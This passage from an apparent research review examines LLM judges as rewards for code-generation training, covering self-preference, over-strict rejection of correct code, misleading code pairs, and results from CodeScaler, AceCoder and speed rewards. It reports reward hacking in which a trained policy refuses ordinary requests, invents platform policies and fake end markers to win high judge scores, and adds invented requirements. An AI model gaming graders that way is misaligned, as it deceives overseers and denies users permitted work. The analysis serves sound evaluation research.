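Documentation explains much of Claude's preference for its own solutions, which usually have a docstring, a description at the top of a function. When only one of the two solutions had a docstring, Claude picked that solution 84% of the time. It also favoured documented code when judging Gemini's solutions against DeepSeek's, where neither solution was its own. When Claude compared its own solutions with Gemini's, which are also documented, it showed no preference for its own.

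Barkhordar and Thapa then removed docstrings, comments and type hints, and gave local variables neutral names. The programs still passed the same tests, but Claude's excess preference for its own code fell from +11.8 points to −1.1. This is good evidence that the preference came from style, but the experiment changed all these features at once, so it can't show which one mattered. The solutions averaged only 7 to 20 lines, and the only flagship model compared, GPT-5, showed no self-preference.

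Telling a judge that its own model family wrote a program also has little effect. When Zhao and colleagues attached such a note to the first program, accuracy on code writing changed by less than 3 points for all three judges.

Other evidence is less direct. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) compared verdicts on Java functions with test results. Of the five most reliable judges, only GPT-4 overrated its own code more than other models' code, and the difference was slight. For general text, *Play Favorites* (2025) found, after controlling for quality, that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to answers from their own model families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

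The bigger risk may be a weak model judging its own work. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that models favour their own wrong answers mostly on tasks they are bad at. Long reasoning before the verdict reduced the effect. This matters for methods like that of Wu and colleagues, in which the policy ranks its own failed attempts. Since those attempts all come from one model, though, the judge can't favour one model over another.

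Normalising the code may protect a learned judge less than a prompted one. A simple trained classifier could still tell GPT-5's normalised code from other models' code in 93% to 96% of pairs, while no prompted model did better than 58%. A judge could learn to use the remaining stylistic differences if its training labels happened to favour one model's code.

### Rejecting correct code

The errors so far arise when a judge compares two programs, but a judge that accepts or rejects one program at a time can also be too strict. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a task description and a program and asked whether the program met the description. They used more than 700 tasks, each with a correct and a buggy program, and three prompts. One prompt asked only for yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for an explanation and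 a corrected program if the answer was no. The table shows the share of correct programs that each model rejected on two standard sets of Python tasks.

| Model | HumanEval, verdict only | HumanEval, with explanation | HumanEval, with explanation and fix | MBPP, verdict only | MBPP, with explanation | MBPP, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
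| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |

Compared with the plain question, the prompt that also asks for a fix raises the rejection rate for every model on both sets. Asking for an explanation but no fix raises the rate a lot for GPT-4o and Llama but lowers it for Mistral. All the prompts ask for the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation can't inform the verdict, and these results don't show that reasoning makes judges worse.

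Some of the rejections may be reasonable. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a description can allow several behaviours, of which the reference program implements only one. But when they sorted the models' reasons for rejecting correct code, 48% were claims of faulty logic, often without an example of an input on which the program would fail. Another 14% cited requirements that the description never stated.

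The stricter prompt catches more bugs. GPT-4o accepted 2.4% of buggy HumanEval programs when asked only for a verdict and none when also asked for a fix. But the stricter prompt is worse for training, because it reduces J, the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong programs, from 0.71 to 0.27. If the errors were random, this would make learning about 2.7 times slower. They probably aren't random, and if the judge enforces requirements that aren't in the task, the policy may learn to satisfy them, for instance by adding input checks that nobody asked for.

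Jin and Chen reduced the problem by running both the original program and the model's proposed fix. If the original passed the tests, they usually overturned the rejection. This cut the average rejection rate on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%, but most models also accepted slightly more buggy programs. The method relies on the benchmark's own tests, so it is little help to developers who use a judge because they have no good tests.

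Newer models can err in the other direction, by accepting wrong code. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, November 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of 90 AI-written patches to Django, a Python web framework. All the patches had passed a benchmark's tests, but stricter checks showed that 55 were wrong. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering. The models rejected the patch in 27 of the 315 reviews of correct patches (9%), but accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches at every setting.

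The two studies differ in more than the age of their models. The Claude reviewers could run code and were prompted to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a defect that matters. The wrong patches were also unusually hard to spot, and for 32 of the 55, the original bug report may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks. A reviewer's strictness therefore seems to depend heavily on the prompt and the code.

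Raising the judge's effort from low to high reduced wrong acceptances more than switching to a larger model did. The share of wrong patches accepted fell from 78% to 51% for Haiku, the smallest model, and from 67% to 45% for Opus, the largest.

### Naming the criterion

A judge may rely on surface impressions because its input doesn't specify what to assess. Liu and colleagues tested this by removing the criterion from their judges' input. Accuracy on security fell from 95.2% to 82.6% for the 12-billion-parameter judge and from 91.8% to 73.9% for the 7-billion one. Accuracy on speed fell by 4 and 9 points respectively. On correctness, the larger judge improved by about 2 points and the smaller one fell by 4.5. Replacing the specific criterion with a general one lowered accuracy by less than 2 points on average, so part of the drop from removing the criterion may come from an input format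 the judges had never seen in training.

Paul and colleagues' judges depend less on the exact criterion. When the prompt for their 8-billion-parameter judge listed all five criteria instead of only the relevant one, average accuracy fell from 89.8% to 88.2%. Accuracy on readability fell the most, by 3.5 points.

Naming the criterion thus helps a judge assess the right quality, particularly security. None of these tests shows that naming the criterion makes a judge ignore comments or flattering notes. Paul and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that judges with criterion prompts are more susceptible to manipulation.

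### Larger judges on deliberately misleading pairs

Aletheia-Adv is a collection of correct–incorrect pairs altered to mislead judges. Paul and colleagues tested their judges on it in three languages. The table also gives each judge's accuracy on the ordinary correctness pairs of the team's own benchmark.

| Parameters | Ordinary pairs | Misleading, C++ | Misleading, Java | Misleading, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
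| 32 billion | 94.3% | 81.4% | 82.1% | 83.0% |
| 14 billion | 92.7% | 76.5% | 77.6% | 79.3% |
| 8 billion | 91.8% | 72.0% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| 4 billion | 89.7% | 68.7% | 71.2% | 69.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 82.8% | 61.4% | 56.9% | 64.3% |
| 0.6 billion | 77.0% | 53.1% | 50.2% | 53.1% |

The smallest judge gets 77% of ordinary pairs right but does little better than guessing on misleading ones. Going from 8 to 32 billion parameters adds only 2.5 points on ordinary pairs but about 9 on misleading ones, so ordinary accuracy understates the benefit of a larger judge. However, the two sets contain different programs, and the pairs in Aletheia-Adv may be harder even without the alterations, so the accuracy gap between the sets is not a clean measure of how much the alterations mislead.

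Size alone doesn't make a judge hard to mislead. Three general-purpose reward models with 70 to 72 billion parameters scored between 52% and 63%. The type of training also matters. Zhu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter judge, trained on test results, and the general-purpose Skywork judge of the same size score almost the same on ordinary correctness pairs. On misleading pairs, Zhu and colleagues' judge scores 72% to 75%, while Skywork scores only 57% to 58%. A developer who compared only their ordinary accuracy would not see that Skywork is much easier to mislead.

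This comparison also shows no visible benefit or harm from naming the criterion in the prompt. The judge of Zhu and colleagues is given no criterion, yet it does about as well on misleading pairs as the 8-billion-parameter judge of Paul and colleagues, which is given one.

### What changes when the policy adapts

All these experiments measure single verdicts on fixed programs. In training, the policy changes its programs in response to the verdicts, so even a cue that rarely changes a verdict in these experiments can matter.

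Suppose a scalar judge adds 0.05 to the score of any program with a certain kind of comment. This can reverse a verdict only if the scores of the two programs being compared were already within 0.05 of each other, so a perturbation experiment would find almost no loss of accuracy. But if the policy writes eight equally good programs, one of which has the comment, that program gets the largest advantage possible in a group of eight. GRPO standardises the scores, so the advantage is the same as if the comment added 5 points. In practice the scores also vary for other reasons, which dilutes the effect, but that variation tends to average out over many tasks, while the comment adds a small advantage on each of them.

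Perturbation experiments can also overstate the danger. A policy that outputs only code can't write a note into the judge's prompt, and it can't sway the judge with comments if developers strip them before judging. Training can reinforce a cue only if the policy sometimes produces it, but this offers little protection, since Egashira and colleagues saw training make a rare trigger common.

Accuracy on misleading pairs has a similar limitation. The 32-billion-parameter judge is wrong on 17% of the Python pairs in Aletheia-Adv, but that figure doesn't show whether the errors are scattered or share a pattern that a policy could learn to reproduce in its code.

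## Training experiments with a correctness judge as the reward

Training a policy on a judge's score and then running its programs directly tests whether the policy learns to exploit the judge's errors. Correctness suits these experiments because benchmark tests provide a true score that doesn't depend on any model's judgment. Policies trained with one recent judge were better than those trained with tests, but policies trained with other judges were mostly worse.

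### AceCoder's judge against its own tests

Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), who built the judge AceCodeRM, published an early comparison of the two rewards in *ACECODER*. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite about 124,000 coding questions and propose around 20 tests for each. A stronger coding model then wrote a program for each question, and they deleted every test that this program failed. About 87,000 questions remained, with 16 tests each on average. If the program is wrong, this filter deletes correct tests and keeps any that share its mistake. The filter still seems to help, since a judge trained on the filtered data chose better programs than one trained without it.

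To make pairs, they sampled 16 programs per question from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which they then trained as the judge. The better program had to pass more than 80% of the tests and lead the other by more than 40 percentage points. The worse one had to pass at least one test, because programs that fail everything often have only a small syntax error or a missing package. These rules gave about 307,000 pairs. The better program in a pair may still fail a few tests, and the pairs include no programs that fail every test, which a policy can write during its own training.

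Zeng and colleagues trained three policies with Reinforce++, which, like GRPO, needs no second network to predict rewards. They trained each policy once on the judge's score and once on a test reward, which was 1 if the code passed every test and 0 otherwise. The table shows the average of nine benchmark scores.

| Starting policy | Before training | Judge as reward | Tests as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
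| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 44.4 | 49.1 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 55.3 | 55.9 |

Training with the judge as the reward worked slightly better than training with tests on one policy and worse on two. Its clearest shortfall was on the base model, which had no prior instruction training. Judge-based training raised that model's HumanEval score from 61.6 to 83.5, almost as much as test-based training did. But on the two full versions of BigCodeBench, whose tasks draw on many software libraries, judge-based training lowered the model's scores by 3 to 4 points, while test-based training raised each by about 3.

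Zeng and colleagues suggest that reward hacking may have caused the poor results. That is plausible, but they don't show a program that exploits the judge, or a judge score that keeps rising while test results fall. A judge trained on short, self-contained functions may instead score library-heavy code inaccurately, in which case the policy could get worse at writing such code without exploiting the judge.

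The same judge was more useful for selecting programs than for training. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, using the judge to pick the best of 64 programs raised the average from 55.2 to 57.8, whereas training on its score raised the average by only 0.1. Selection leaves the policy unchanged, so the judge still scores the kind of program it was trained on.

Before AceCoder, *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) described a judge trained on compiler and test results, which DeepSeek used because some problems had too few tests for a reliable pass-or-fail reward. On two internal sets of LeetCode problems, training on the judge's score clearly beat training on the raw compiler and test results. But six months later, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* described using test results as the reward for LeetCode problems, on the grounds that rule-based checks resist manipulation. The survey *Reward Engineering for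 Software Tasks* (2026) recommends running the code whenever tests exist. It cites Posterior-GRPO, a method that counts a judge's score for the policy's reasoning only if the program passes its tests.

### How CodeScaler makes its pairs and its reward

Zhu and colleagues took their pairs from a GRPO run that trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 250 steps on DeepCoder, a set of 24,000 contest problems with verified tests, sampling eight programs per problem. They discarded the programs from the first 100 steps, then paired programs that passed every test with programs for the same problem that failed at least one. This gave 52,574 on-policy pairs, about a sixth as many as AceCoder had. The judge was therefore trained on the mistakes of a policy that was already learning, which are the mistakes it must detect when it serves as the reward.

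They also added mismatched pairs, equal to about 30% of the original number, in which the worse program solves a different problem. These pairs are meant to stop a policy from earning reward with polished but irrelevant code. Finally, they fine-tuned the general-purpose judge Skywork-Reward-V2 on all the pairs and called the result CodeScaler.

During policy training, a response gets a reward of 0 unless it contains exactly one block of code that parses. A valid program with judge score z gets ln(1 + e^z), which is always positive. About 32% of the policy's programs scored below zero at the start, so using raw scores as rewards would have ranked unparseable code above them. The table shows the effect on an invented group of four programs.

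| Program | Judge's score | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4.02 | 1.64 | 1.40 |
| B | 1 | 1.31 | −0.02 | 0.20 |
| C | −3 | 0.05 | −0.79 | −1.40 |
| D (doesn't parse) | none | 0 | −0.82 | −0.20 |

With the transformation, D scores lowest, just below C. With raw scores, training would penalise C much more than D, and the policy might learn that broken code is safer than a bad attempt. In the training runs, the share of invalid responses fell from 30–37% early on to about 7% for the 8-billion-parameter policy and 1.3% for a 14-billion-parameter one.

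### One judge beats tests and two fall short

Zhu and colleagues then trained fresh copies of both base models on the DeepCoder problems with four different rewards. The scores are averages over four benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-14B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.0 | 31.8 |
| Skywork | 29.3 | 35.1 |
| AceCodeRM | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| Tests | 37.0 | 39.1 |
| CodeScaler | 38.6 | 43.4 |

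On the smaller model, CodeScaler's lead over using tests as the reward comes mostly from harder contest problems. The score on Codeforces problems rose from 16.4 to 19.6, while the score on MBPP's basic Python tasks stayed the same. Zhu and colleagues report no repeated runs, so chance could account for much of the 1.5-point lead on this model. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 4.2-point lead on the larger model.

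CodeScaler attributes the gains to its dense reward, which still ranks the programs in a group when all of them pass or all of them fail the tests. But Skywork and AceCodeRM also give dense rewards, and both did worse than tests. The extra signal helps only if the judge's ranking is accurate enough, and a bad ranking adds noise to groups where tests would have given no training signal.

The table doesn't show that CodeScaler also had the advantage of having learned from test results on the same 24,000 problems, so both policies in the comparison relied on tests, one of them indirectly. The full procedure runs test-based training, trains a judge on the outcome, and then starts a new policy from scratch. The policy trained on tests alone had only one test-based training run, and the experiment doesn't control for the additional computation.

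Results on other problem sets are better evidence that the judge can replace tests. On KodCode and rStarCoder, two collections with machine-written tests, training with CodeScaler as the reward beat training with those tests. The gain on KodCode was 1.7 points for both the smaller and larger policies, and the gain on rStarCoder was 0.6 points for the smaller policy and 2.2 for the larger. A judge trained on good tests can apparently carry some of their quality over to problems with weaker tests.

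This benefit depends on the labels. Zhu and colleagues built a second judge the same way, from a training run on KodCode, then used both judges to train Qwen3-8B-Base on rStarCoder.

| Reward on rStarCoder problems | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| rStarCoder's own tests | 23.3 | 29.4 | 13.2 |
| Judge trained on KodCode results | 23.8 | 28.2 | 11.6 |
| Judge trained on DeepCoder results | 24.5 | 30.8 | 16.0 |

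The judge trained on KodCode's weaker tests does worse than rStarCoder's own tests on two of the three benchmarks. Replacing machine-written tests with a judge trained on other machine-written tests gains little or nothing.

### What the ablations separate

To measure the contribution of CodeScaler's parts, Zhu and colleagues added the syntax check and the reward transformation to the original Skywork judge, without retraining it. The trained policy's average score over the four benchmarks rose from 29.3 to 32.0. Replacing Skywork with CodeScaler then raised it to 38.6. So about 70% of the total gain comes from retraining the judge on code pairs, and about 30% from the check and the transformation together. Zhu and colleagues did not test the check or the transformation on its own, or CodeScaler without either.

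AceCodeRM apparently had neither the check nor the transformation in these runs. If the two had raised its score as much as they raised Skywork's, it would have reached about 35.9, still below the 37.0 from tests.

The stricter rule for labelling pairs explains little of AceCodeRM's deficit. Zhu and colleagues also trained a judge on pairs in which the better program only had to pass more than 70% of the tests. The policy trained with this judge scored 37.9, still higher than the policy trained with tests as the reward. It did better than the policy trained with the standard judge on CodeContests and Codeforces but scored almost 5 points lower on MBPP. Size doesn't explain the deficit either, since training with a 1.7-billion-parameter CodeScaler produced a better policy (35.4) than training with the 7-billion-parameter AceCodeRM.

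Unlike AceCodeRM, CodeScaler also had verified tests, pairs from a policy in training, a newer starting model, and earlier exposure to the training problems. The KodCode comparison suggests that test quality matters, although it changes the problems along with the tests. No experiment isolates the benefit of the on-policy pairs, so the comparison with AceCodeRM can't show that they caused the difference in results.

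The evidence that mismatched pairs help is also indirect. Zhu and colleagues measured their effect by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen good program outscores a randomly chosen bad one. On a held-out set that included solutions to the wrong problem, AUC rose from 0.911 without mismatched pairs to 0.990 with them. But Zhu and colleagues did not train a policy with a judge that lacked these pairs. A judge trained without the pairs still gave mismatched programs an average score of −6.9, which the transformation turns into a reward of 0.001. The average mismatched program would therefore have earned almost no reward. The extra pairs would matter mainly for the unusual programs that fool the judge, which policy training could make common.

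### Longer runs and more problems

Zhu and colleagues looked for over-optimisation by extending the run on Qwen3-8B-Base from 250 to 650 steps. The judge's score and the share of programs that passed the tests both kept rising. This is good evidence that the policy did not hack the judge during those 650 steps, but they cover only about three and a half passes through the problems, and a longer run or a more capable policy could still find a weakness in the judge.

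They also added 20,000 new problems written by GPT-4o, for which they had no tests. Training on all 44,000 problems with CodeScaler brought Qwen3-8B-Base to 39.6, one point higher than training on the original 24,000. The policy trained with AceCodeRM got steadily worse as training continued and scored 32.4.

The Skywork run collapsed, with responses becoming extremely long and the judge's scores dropping rapidly. Zhu and colleagues therefore report the best version saved before the collapse, which scored 31.0. This wasn't over-optimisation in the usual sense, because the policy was getting low scores from the judge as well as failing the tests.

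CodeScaler's remaining errors suggest a weakness that a policy might exploit. Zhu and colleagues examined 347 groups in which the top-scoring program was wrong. They found that these programs were 28% longer than correct top-scoring programs and had 37% more keywords associated with algorithms, and they conclude that the judge relies partly on length. However, the two sets of programs answer different problems, and harder problems tend to need longer code and produce more mistakes, so difficulty could explain some of the pattern.

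One of their examples avoids this confound because both programs attempt the same problem, finding the fewest swaps needed to move all black balls to the right. A correct solution of 278 characters scored 4.0. A wrong solution of 661 characters, which moved the black balls to the left and had a comment on almost every step, scored 7.5.

### Judges that select well can still train badly

The results of Zhu and colleagues suggest that using best-of-8 selection to choose a judge for training is risky. Developers might hope to do this because best-of-8 selection takes much less compute than reinforcement learning.

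| Judge | Average when it picks the best of 8 | Average of the policy trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8B | 41.2 | 29.3 |
| AceCodeRM, 7B | 40.5 | 33.2 |
| CodeScaler, 1.7B | 38.2 | 35.4 |
| CodeScaler, 4B | 39.8 | 37.2 |
| CodeScaler, 8B | 44.2 | 38.6 |

Skywork comes second for selection and last for training. The syntax check and transformation account for some of this, but even with both, Skywork's policy reached only 32.0, less than the policy trained on the smallest CodeScaler. The policies also differ, because the main selection experiments used ReasonFlux-Coder-7B, whereas CodeScaler learned from the programs of Qwen3-8B-Base, the model it later trained. (Small differences in the selection column mean little, since the paper elsewhere gives 42.9 for the largest CodeScaler.)

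When used to pick among generated programs, the largest CodeScaler performed about as well as CURE, the much slower method that writes and runs its own tests. It also helped with models outside the Qwen family. On CodeContests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 15.9 with a single program and 21.8 when CodeScaler picked one of eight, compared with 19.7 for Skywork and 20.1 for AceCodeRM. On short problems in five programming languages, CodeScaler's lead over Skywork was at most 2 points.

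*SWE-RM* reports a starker example from repository repair. Two judges improved selection by similar amounts, 4.7 and 4.5 points, but training went smoothly with one and collapsed with the other. The judge that led to the collapse had an AUC 0.095 lower, and its scores were about three times further from the actual chances of success. The paper's final judge avoids these problems, and training with it raised the share of solved tasks by 3 points over test-based training.

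The discrepancy makes sense because selection uses only the top of the ranking, while training uses all of it. Suppose three of eight programs are correct, and a judge ranks one of them first and the other two last. Best-of-8 selection succeeds, but GRPO makes two of the three correct programs less likely. *SWE-RM* also stresses calibration, meaning that a score of 0.9 should correspond to a 90% chance of success. But if training standardises rewards within each group, an error that shifts every score for a task by the same amount has no effect, so the poor ranking seems the more likely cause of the collapse. This remains a hypothesis because the comparison covers only two judges.

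### More accurate judgements and better policies

Accuracy on single judgements can be just as misleading. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested this with prompted judges on medical and scientific questions, not code. For each answer, a judge either marked each criterion on a list as true or false, or rated it from 0 to 10. They trained two small policies with GRPO on both kinds of verdict, and a larger model graded the results.

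Rewarding the policy with the judge's ratings gave better results than rewarding it with the judge's true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons. With GPT-OSS-20B, the stronger of the two judges, ratings gave the better policy in 7 of 8 comparisons, even though they agreed with the reference labels less often than the verdicts did in every setting. The average gain in those eight comparisons was only about one point on a 100-point scale.

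Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to ties. Several answers often meet the same number of criteria and get the same reward, so GRPO can't learn which of them is better. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings. A somewhat less accurate judge can therefore be more useful for training if it separates answers that a coarser judge would treat as equal. This supports the claim that CodeScaler benefits from a dense reward, but the failures of Skywork and AceCodeRM show that finer scores can't make up for a poor ranking.

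The more accurate judge was sometimes also the more useful reward. Asking the judge for its verdict before its explanation produced the best policy in 12 of 16 settings and the most accurate judgements in 5 of 8. Asking it to assess all the criteria in one call lowered accuracy in 7 of 8 settings and usually produced a worse policy.

### What policies learned from judges that reason

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied whether more capable judges resist hacking, using general instructions such as essay requests, again not code. They followed the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, with gpt-oss-120b, a large reasoning model, as the gold judge that labels the smaller judges' training data and scores the policies from 0 to 9.

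Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. Policies trained on judges that didn't reason earned close to the maximum score from their own judge, while their gold score rose and then fell. This happened with judges of every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

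A Llama-3.1-8B model trained with a reasoning judge learned to get high gold scores by refusing requests and inventing policies to justify the refusals. Reasoning judges had seemed to solve the problem, because with 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions the gold score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. But when Liu, Yu and colleagues inspected 100 of the model's outputs, all of them followed this strategy. Asked for a 350-word essay on good habits, the model refused on the grounds that a platform policy forbade writing text. It then wrote a marker to suggest that the response had ended, praised the refusal as correct, and invented the text of a policy banning exactly this request. The gold judge accepted the invented policy and gave the refusal a 9.

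Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target the trick didn't stop it. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, where the policy beat the baseline model in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons and ranked above Gemini 2.5.

Agreement with the gold judge did not predict any of this. In the table, an agreement score of 100 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

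| Judge used for training | Agreement with the gold judge | Policy's gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 86.0 | Rises, then falls |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

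The 4-billion-parameter judge agrees with the gold judge no more often than the three judges whose policies failed. Unlike them, it was trained on the gold judge's written reasoning. Liu, Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that detailed supervision matters. But the small judge may also have learned the gold judge's weaknesses from that reasoning, so a policy that learned to fool the small judge could fool the gold judge too. The rising gold score would then reflect shared weaknesses more than better training.

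A pairwise version of the experiment had much the same result. The reward was each answer's win rate within its group, and training took about six times as long as with single scores. The policy trained on a reasoning judge learned to add invented requirements to the user's request. Its own answer met these requirements and the competing answer didn't, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as real.

This particular trick would fail in the correctness experiments, because a refusal passes no tests and would also fail CodeScaler's syntax check. The danger is greater for qualities such as readability, where a model's opinion may be the only measure of the true score and a policy could put false claims in comments.

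### Training the policy and the judge together

The longer a policy trains against a fixed judge, the more chances it has to exploit the judge's weaknesses, which is an argument for updating the two together. Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, tried a simple version in which one model is both policy and judge. They trained a single adapter, a small set of added weights, on top of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct. After each GRPO update, they also trained the same adapter to pick the better of two programs it had generated and to repair programs that had failed.

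Batjargal and Tomuro compared co-training with GRPO alone, using 311 training problems from MBPP. After five rounds, the model trained with GRPO alone solved 79.6% of HumanEval problems, the same as before training, and the co-trained model solved 77.1%. The co-trained model moved about 34 times as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, even though its KL penalty was stronger. Its programs also shrank from 185 tokens to 95 on average, while the GRPO-only model's stayed near 180. Batjargal and Tomuro suspect that learning to answer with a single letter, as the comparison task requires, made the co-trained model's output shorter.

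The difference on HumanEval is only about four problems out of 164, from one run of each method. The change in KL divergence is much clearer, but the co-trained model also received more updates, and no control run had the same number. The experiment provides little evidence about hacking a learned judge, because the reward came from unit tests throughout. Comparing programs also had only a twentieth of the weight given to repairing them, so the change in KL divergence may be due more to the repair training than to the judging.

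## Training experiments on speed and readability

Developers who train a policy on a correctness judge can check the result by running tests. They can check speed in a similar way with a timer, which gives a true but noisy score. Readability mostly lacks such a check because static analysers, which scan source code for known problems without running it, measure only parts of it, and human readers often disagree about the rest. The experiments therefore leave open whether a learned judge is needed for speed, and whether a policy that scores better on readability writes more readable code.

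### An early judge of speed

Nichols, Polasam and colleagues (2024) describe an early training run with a learned judge of speed in *Performance-Aligned LLMs for Generating Fast Code*. They ran human submissions to 13,610 contest problems and recorded how long the correct ones took. The resulting dataset has 4.5 million samples in C++, Java and Python.

Contest code differs from most scientific and production code, so the researchers added 10,000 synthetic samples. For each one, the language model Gemini Pro 1.0 was given a few lines of existing code and generated a problem based on them, along with a fast solution and a slow one. Nobody timed the solutions, so the labels reflect only which one was meant to be faster.

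In each contest pair, the better program was one of the five fastest solutions to a problem, and the worse one usually came from the slower half. In 5% of pairs, the worse program was instead an incorrect one, so that the judge would also learn to mark down wrong code.

Ordinary Bradley–Terry training ignores how much faster the better program is. Nichols and colleagues put this information back by subtracting a margin μ from the gap between the two scores. The loss for one pair is

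−ln σ(r(fast) − r(slow) − μ), where μ = min(3, runtime of slow / runtime of fast).

Synthetic pairs have no runtimes, so their margin is 0.

Suppose the judge scores the faster program 2 points higher. Without a margin, the loss is 0.13 and training has little left to correct. With the margin, the loss is 0.47 if the slower program takes 1.5 times as long. If it takes three times as long or more, the loss is 1.31, and training keeps pushing the scores apart. The judge therefore learns to score programs further apart when their speeds differ more. Capping the margin at 3 keeps a few extremely slow programs from dominating training.

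The judge scored the faster program higher in 93% of held-out pairs. But most of these pairs contained one of the fastest solutions and one from the slower half, and a policy's attempts at a single task usually differ much less in speed.

### What the judge added to measured runtime

During reinforcement learning, the judge scored only the programs written for synthetic problems. For contest problems, Nichols and colleagues ran the policy's code instead. The reward for a wrong program was −1. The reward for a correct one was the median runtime of the existing submissions divided by the program's own runtime, minus 1. A program of median speed therefore gets 0, one that is twice as fast gets 1, and one that takes twice as long gets −0.5. A correct program, however slow, always gets more than a wrong one.

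They then tested the policy on ParEval, a benchmark of serial and parallel code unlike the contest problems. For serial code, the expected speedup over the benchmark's baseline programs rose from 0.9 to 1.6. For parallel code written with OpenMP and run on eight processor cores, the expected speedup over a sequential baseline rose from 1.9 to 4.5. The policy also wrote correct programs more often.

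These figures compare the final policy with the original model, so they include the effect of an earlier stage of supervised training on fast solutions. Nichols and colleagues also tried a variant of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) with the same margin in its loss. DPO trains the policy directly on pairs, without a separate judge. The variant produced faster code than supervised training alone but slower code than reinforcement learning. This comparison doesn't isolate the judge's effect, because reinforcement learning also used timings of the policy's own contest programs.

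Another experiment removed all the synthetic data. The policy trained without it did about as well or slightly better on contest problems and serial code, but it wrote slower parallel code and did worse at speeding up PolyBench, a set of 30 small numerical programs. Synthetic data evidently helped on code unlike contest solutions. But removing it took away both the synthetic examples used in supervised training and the problems that the judge scored, so either change could explain the worse results. Keeping the examples and dropping only the judge's reward would have separated the two effects.

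The run is also a weak test of over-optimisation. The policy ended at a KL divergence of only 0.29 from the supervised model, so training had not moved it far towards programs that the judge overrates. The run is good evidence that a speed judge can be part of successful training, but it doesn't show that the judge caused the improvement.

### Why measured runtime is a difficult reward

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports little benefit from timing every program, a seemingly simple way to avoid the judge's errors. Adding a reward for shorter average runtime to an ordinary test reward raised the share of programs that were correct and ranked among the fastest 30% of human solutions by only 0.6 percentage points.

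One reason was that the original contest tests took 0.088 seconds on average, so a disturbance of a few hundredths of a second could decide which program looked faster. Another was that when the computers that ran the training also timed the programs, an unchanged program's rank among human solutions moved by 41 percentage points on average across repeated timings.

The random noise here was large enough relative to the real differences to obscure most of the signal, although in theory such noise does less harm than a judge's systematic errors.

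Chambon and colleagues therefore generated tests with much larger inputs and moved the timing to isolated machines. They also selected 1,302 problems on which the runtimes of correct human solutions varied enough to be worth ranking, and used 1,000 of them for training. Even with these changes, simply rewarding a shorter total runtime lowered the share of programs that were correct by 2% to 4%, while raising the share that were both correct and faster than the human median by 15% in relative terms.

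The more elaborate rewards require every program to pass all the correctness tests and use a separate signal for speed. That signal can come from choosing which speed tests to run, from setting time limits, or from ranking the program against human solutions afterwards. The table compares the strongest of these set-ups with training on correctness alone, using the share of programs that are correct and at least as fast as the human median.

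| Model | Correctness reward | Correctness and speed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 18.0% | 31.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 21.1% | 39.6% |
| CWM, 32B | 30.7% | 50.4% |

The overall share of correct programs stayed about the same, so the policies were writing faster programs rather than just more correct ones. There is still room for better algorithms. On a separate benchmark, CWM's solutions improved the complexity class (how runtime grows with input size) 13% of the time, compared with 22% for the fastest human submissions.

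To avoid a full training run for every candidate reward, Chambon and colleagues first applied each one to existing human solutions and checked how reliably faster solutions passed more often than slower ones. This check predicted the policy's results well in later runs with the 7-billion-parameter model, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.83 in magnitude. Developers could run the same check on a learned speed judge before training on it. But a good result would not rule out reward hacking, because human solutions may not contain the patterns that a policy would learn to exploit.

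### Rewarding speed only after the tests pass

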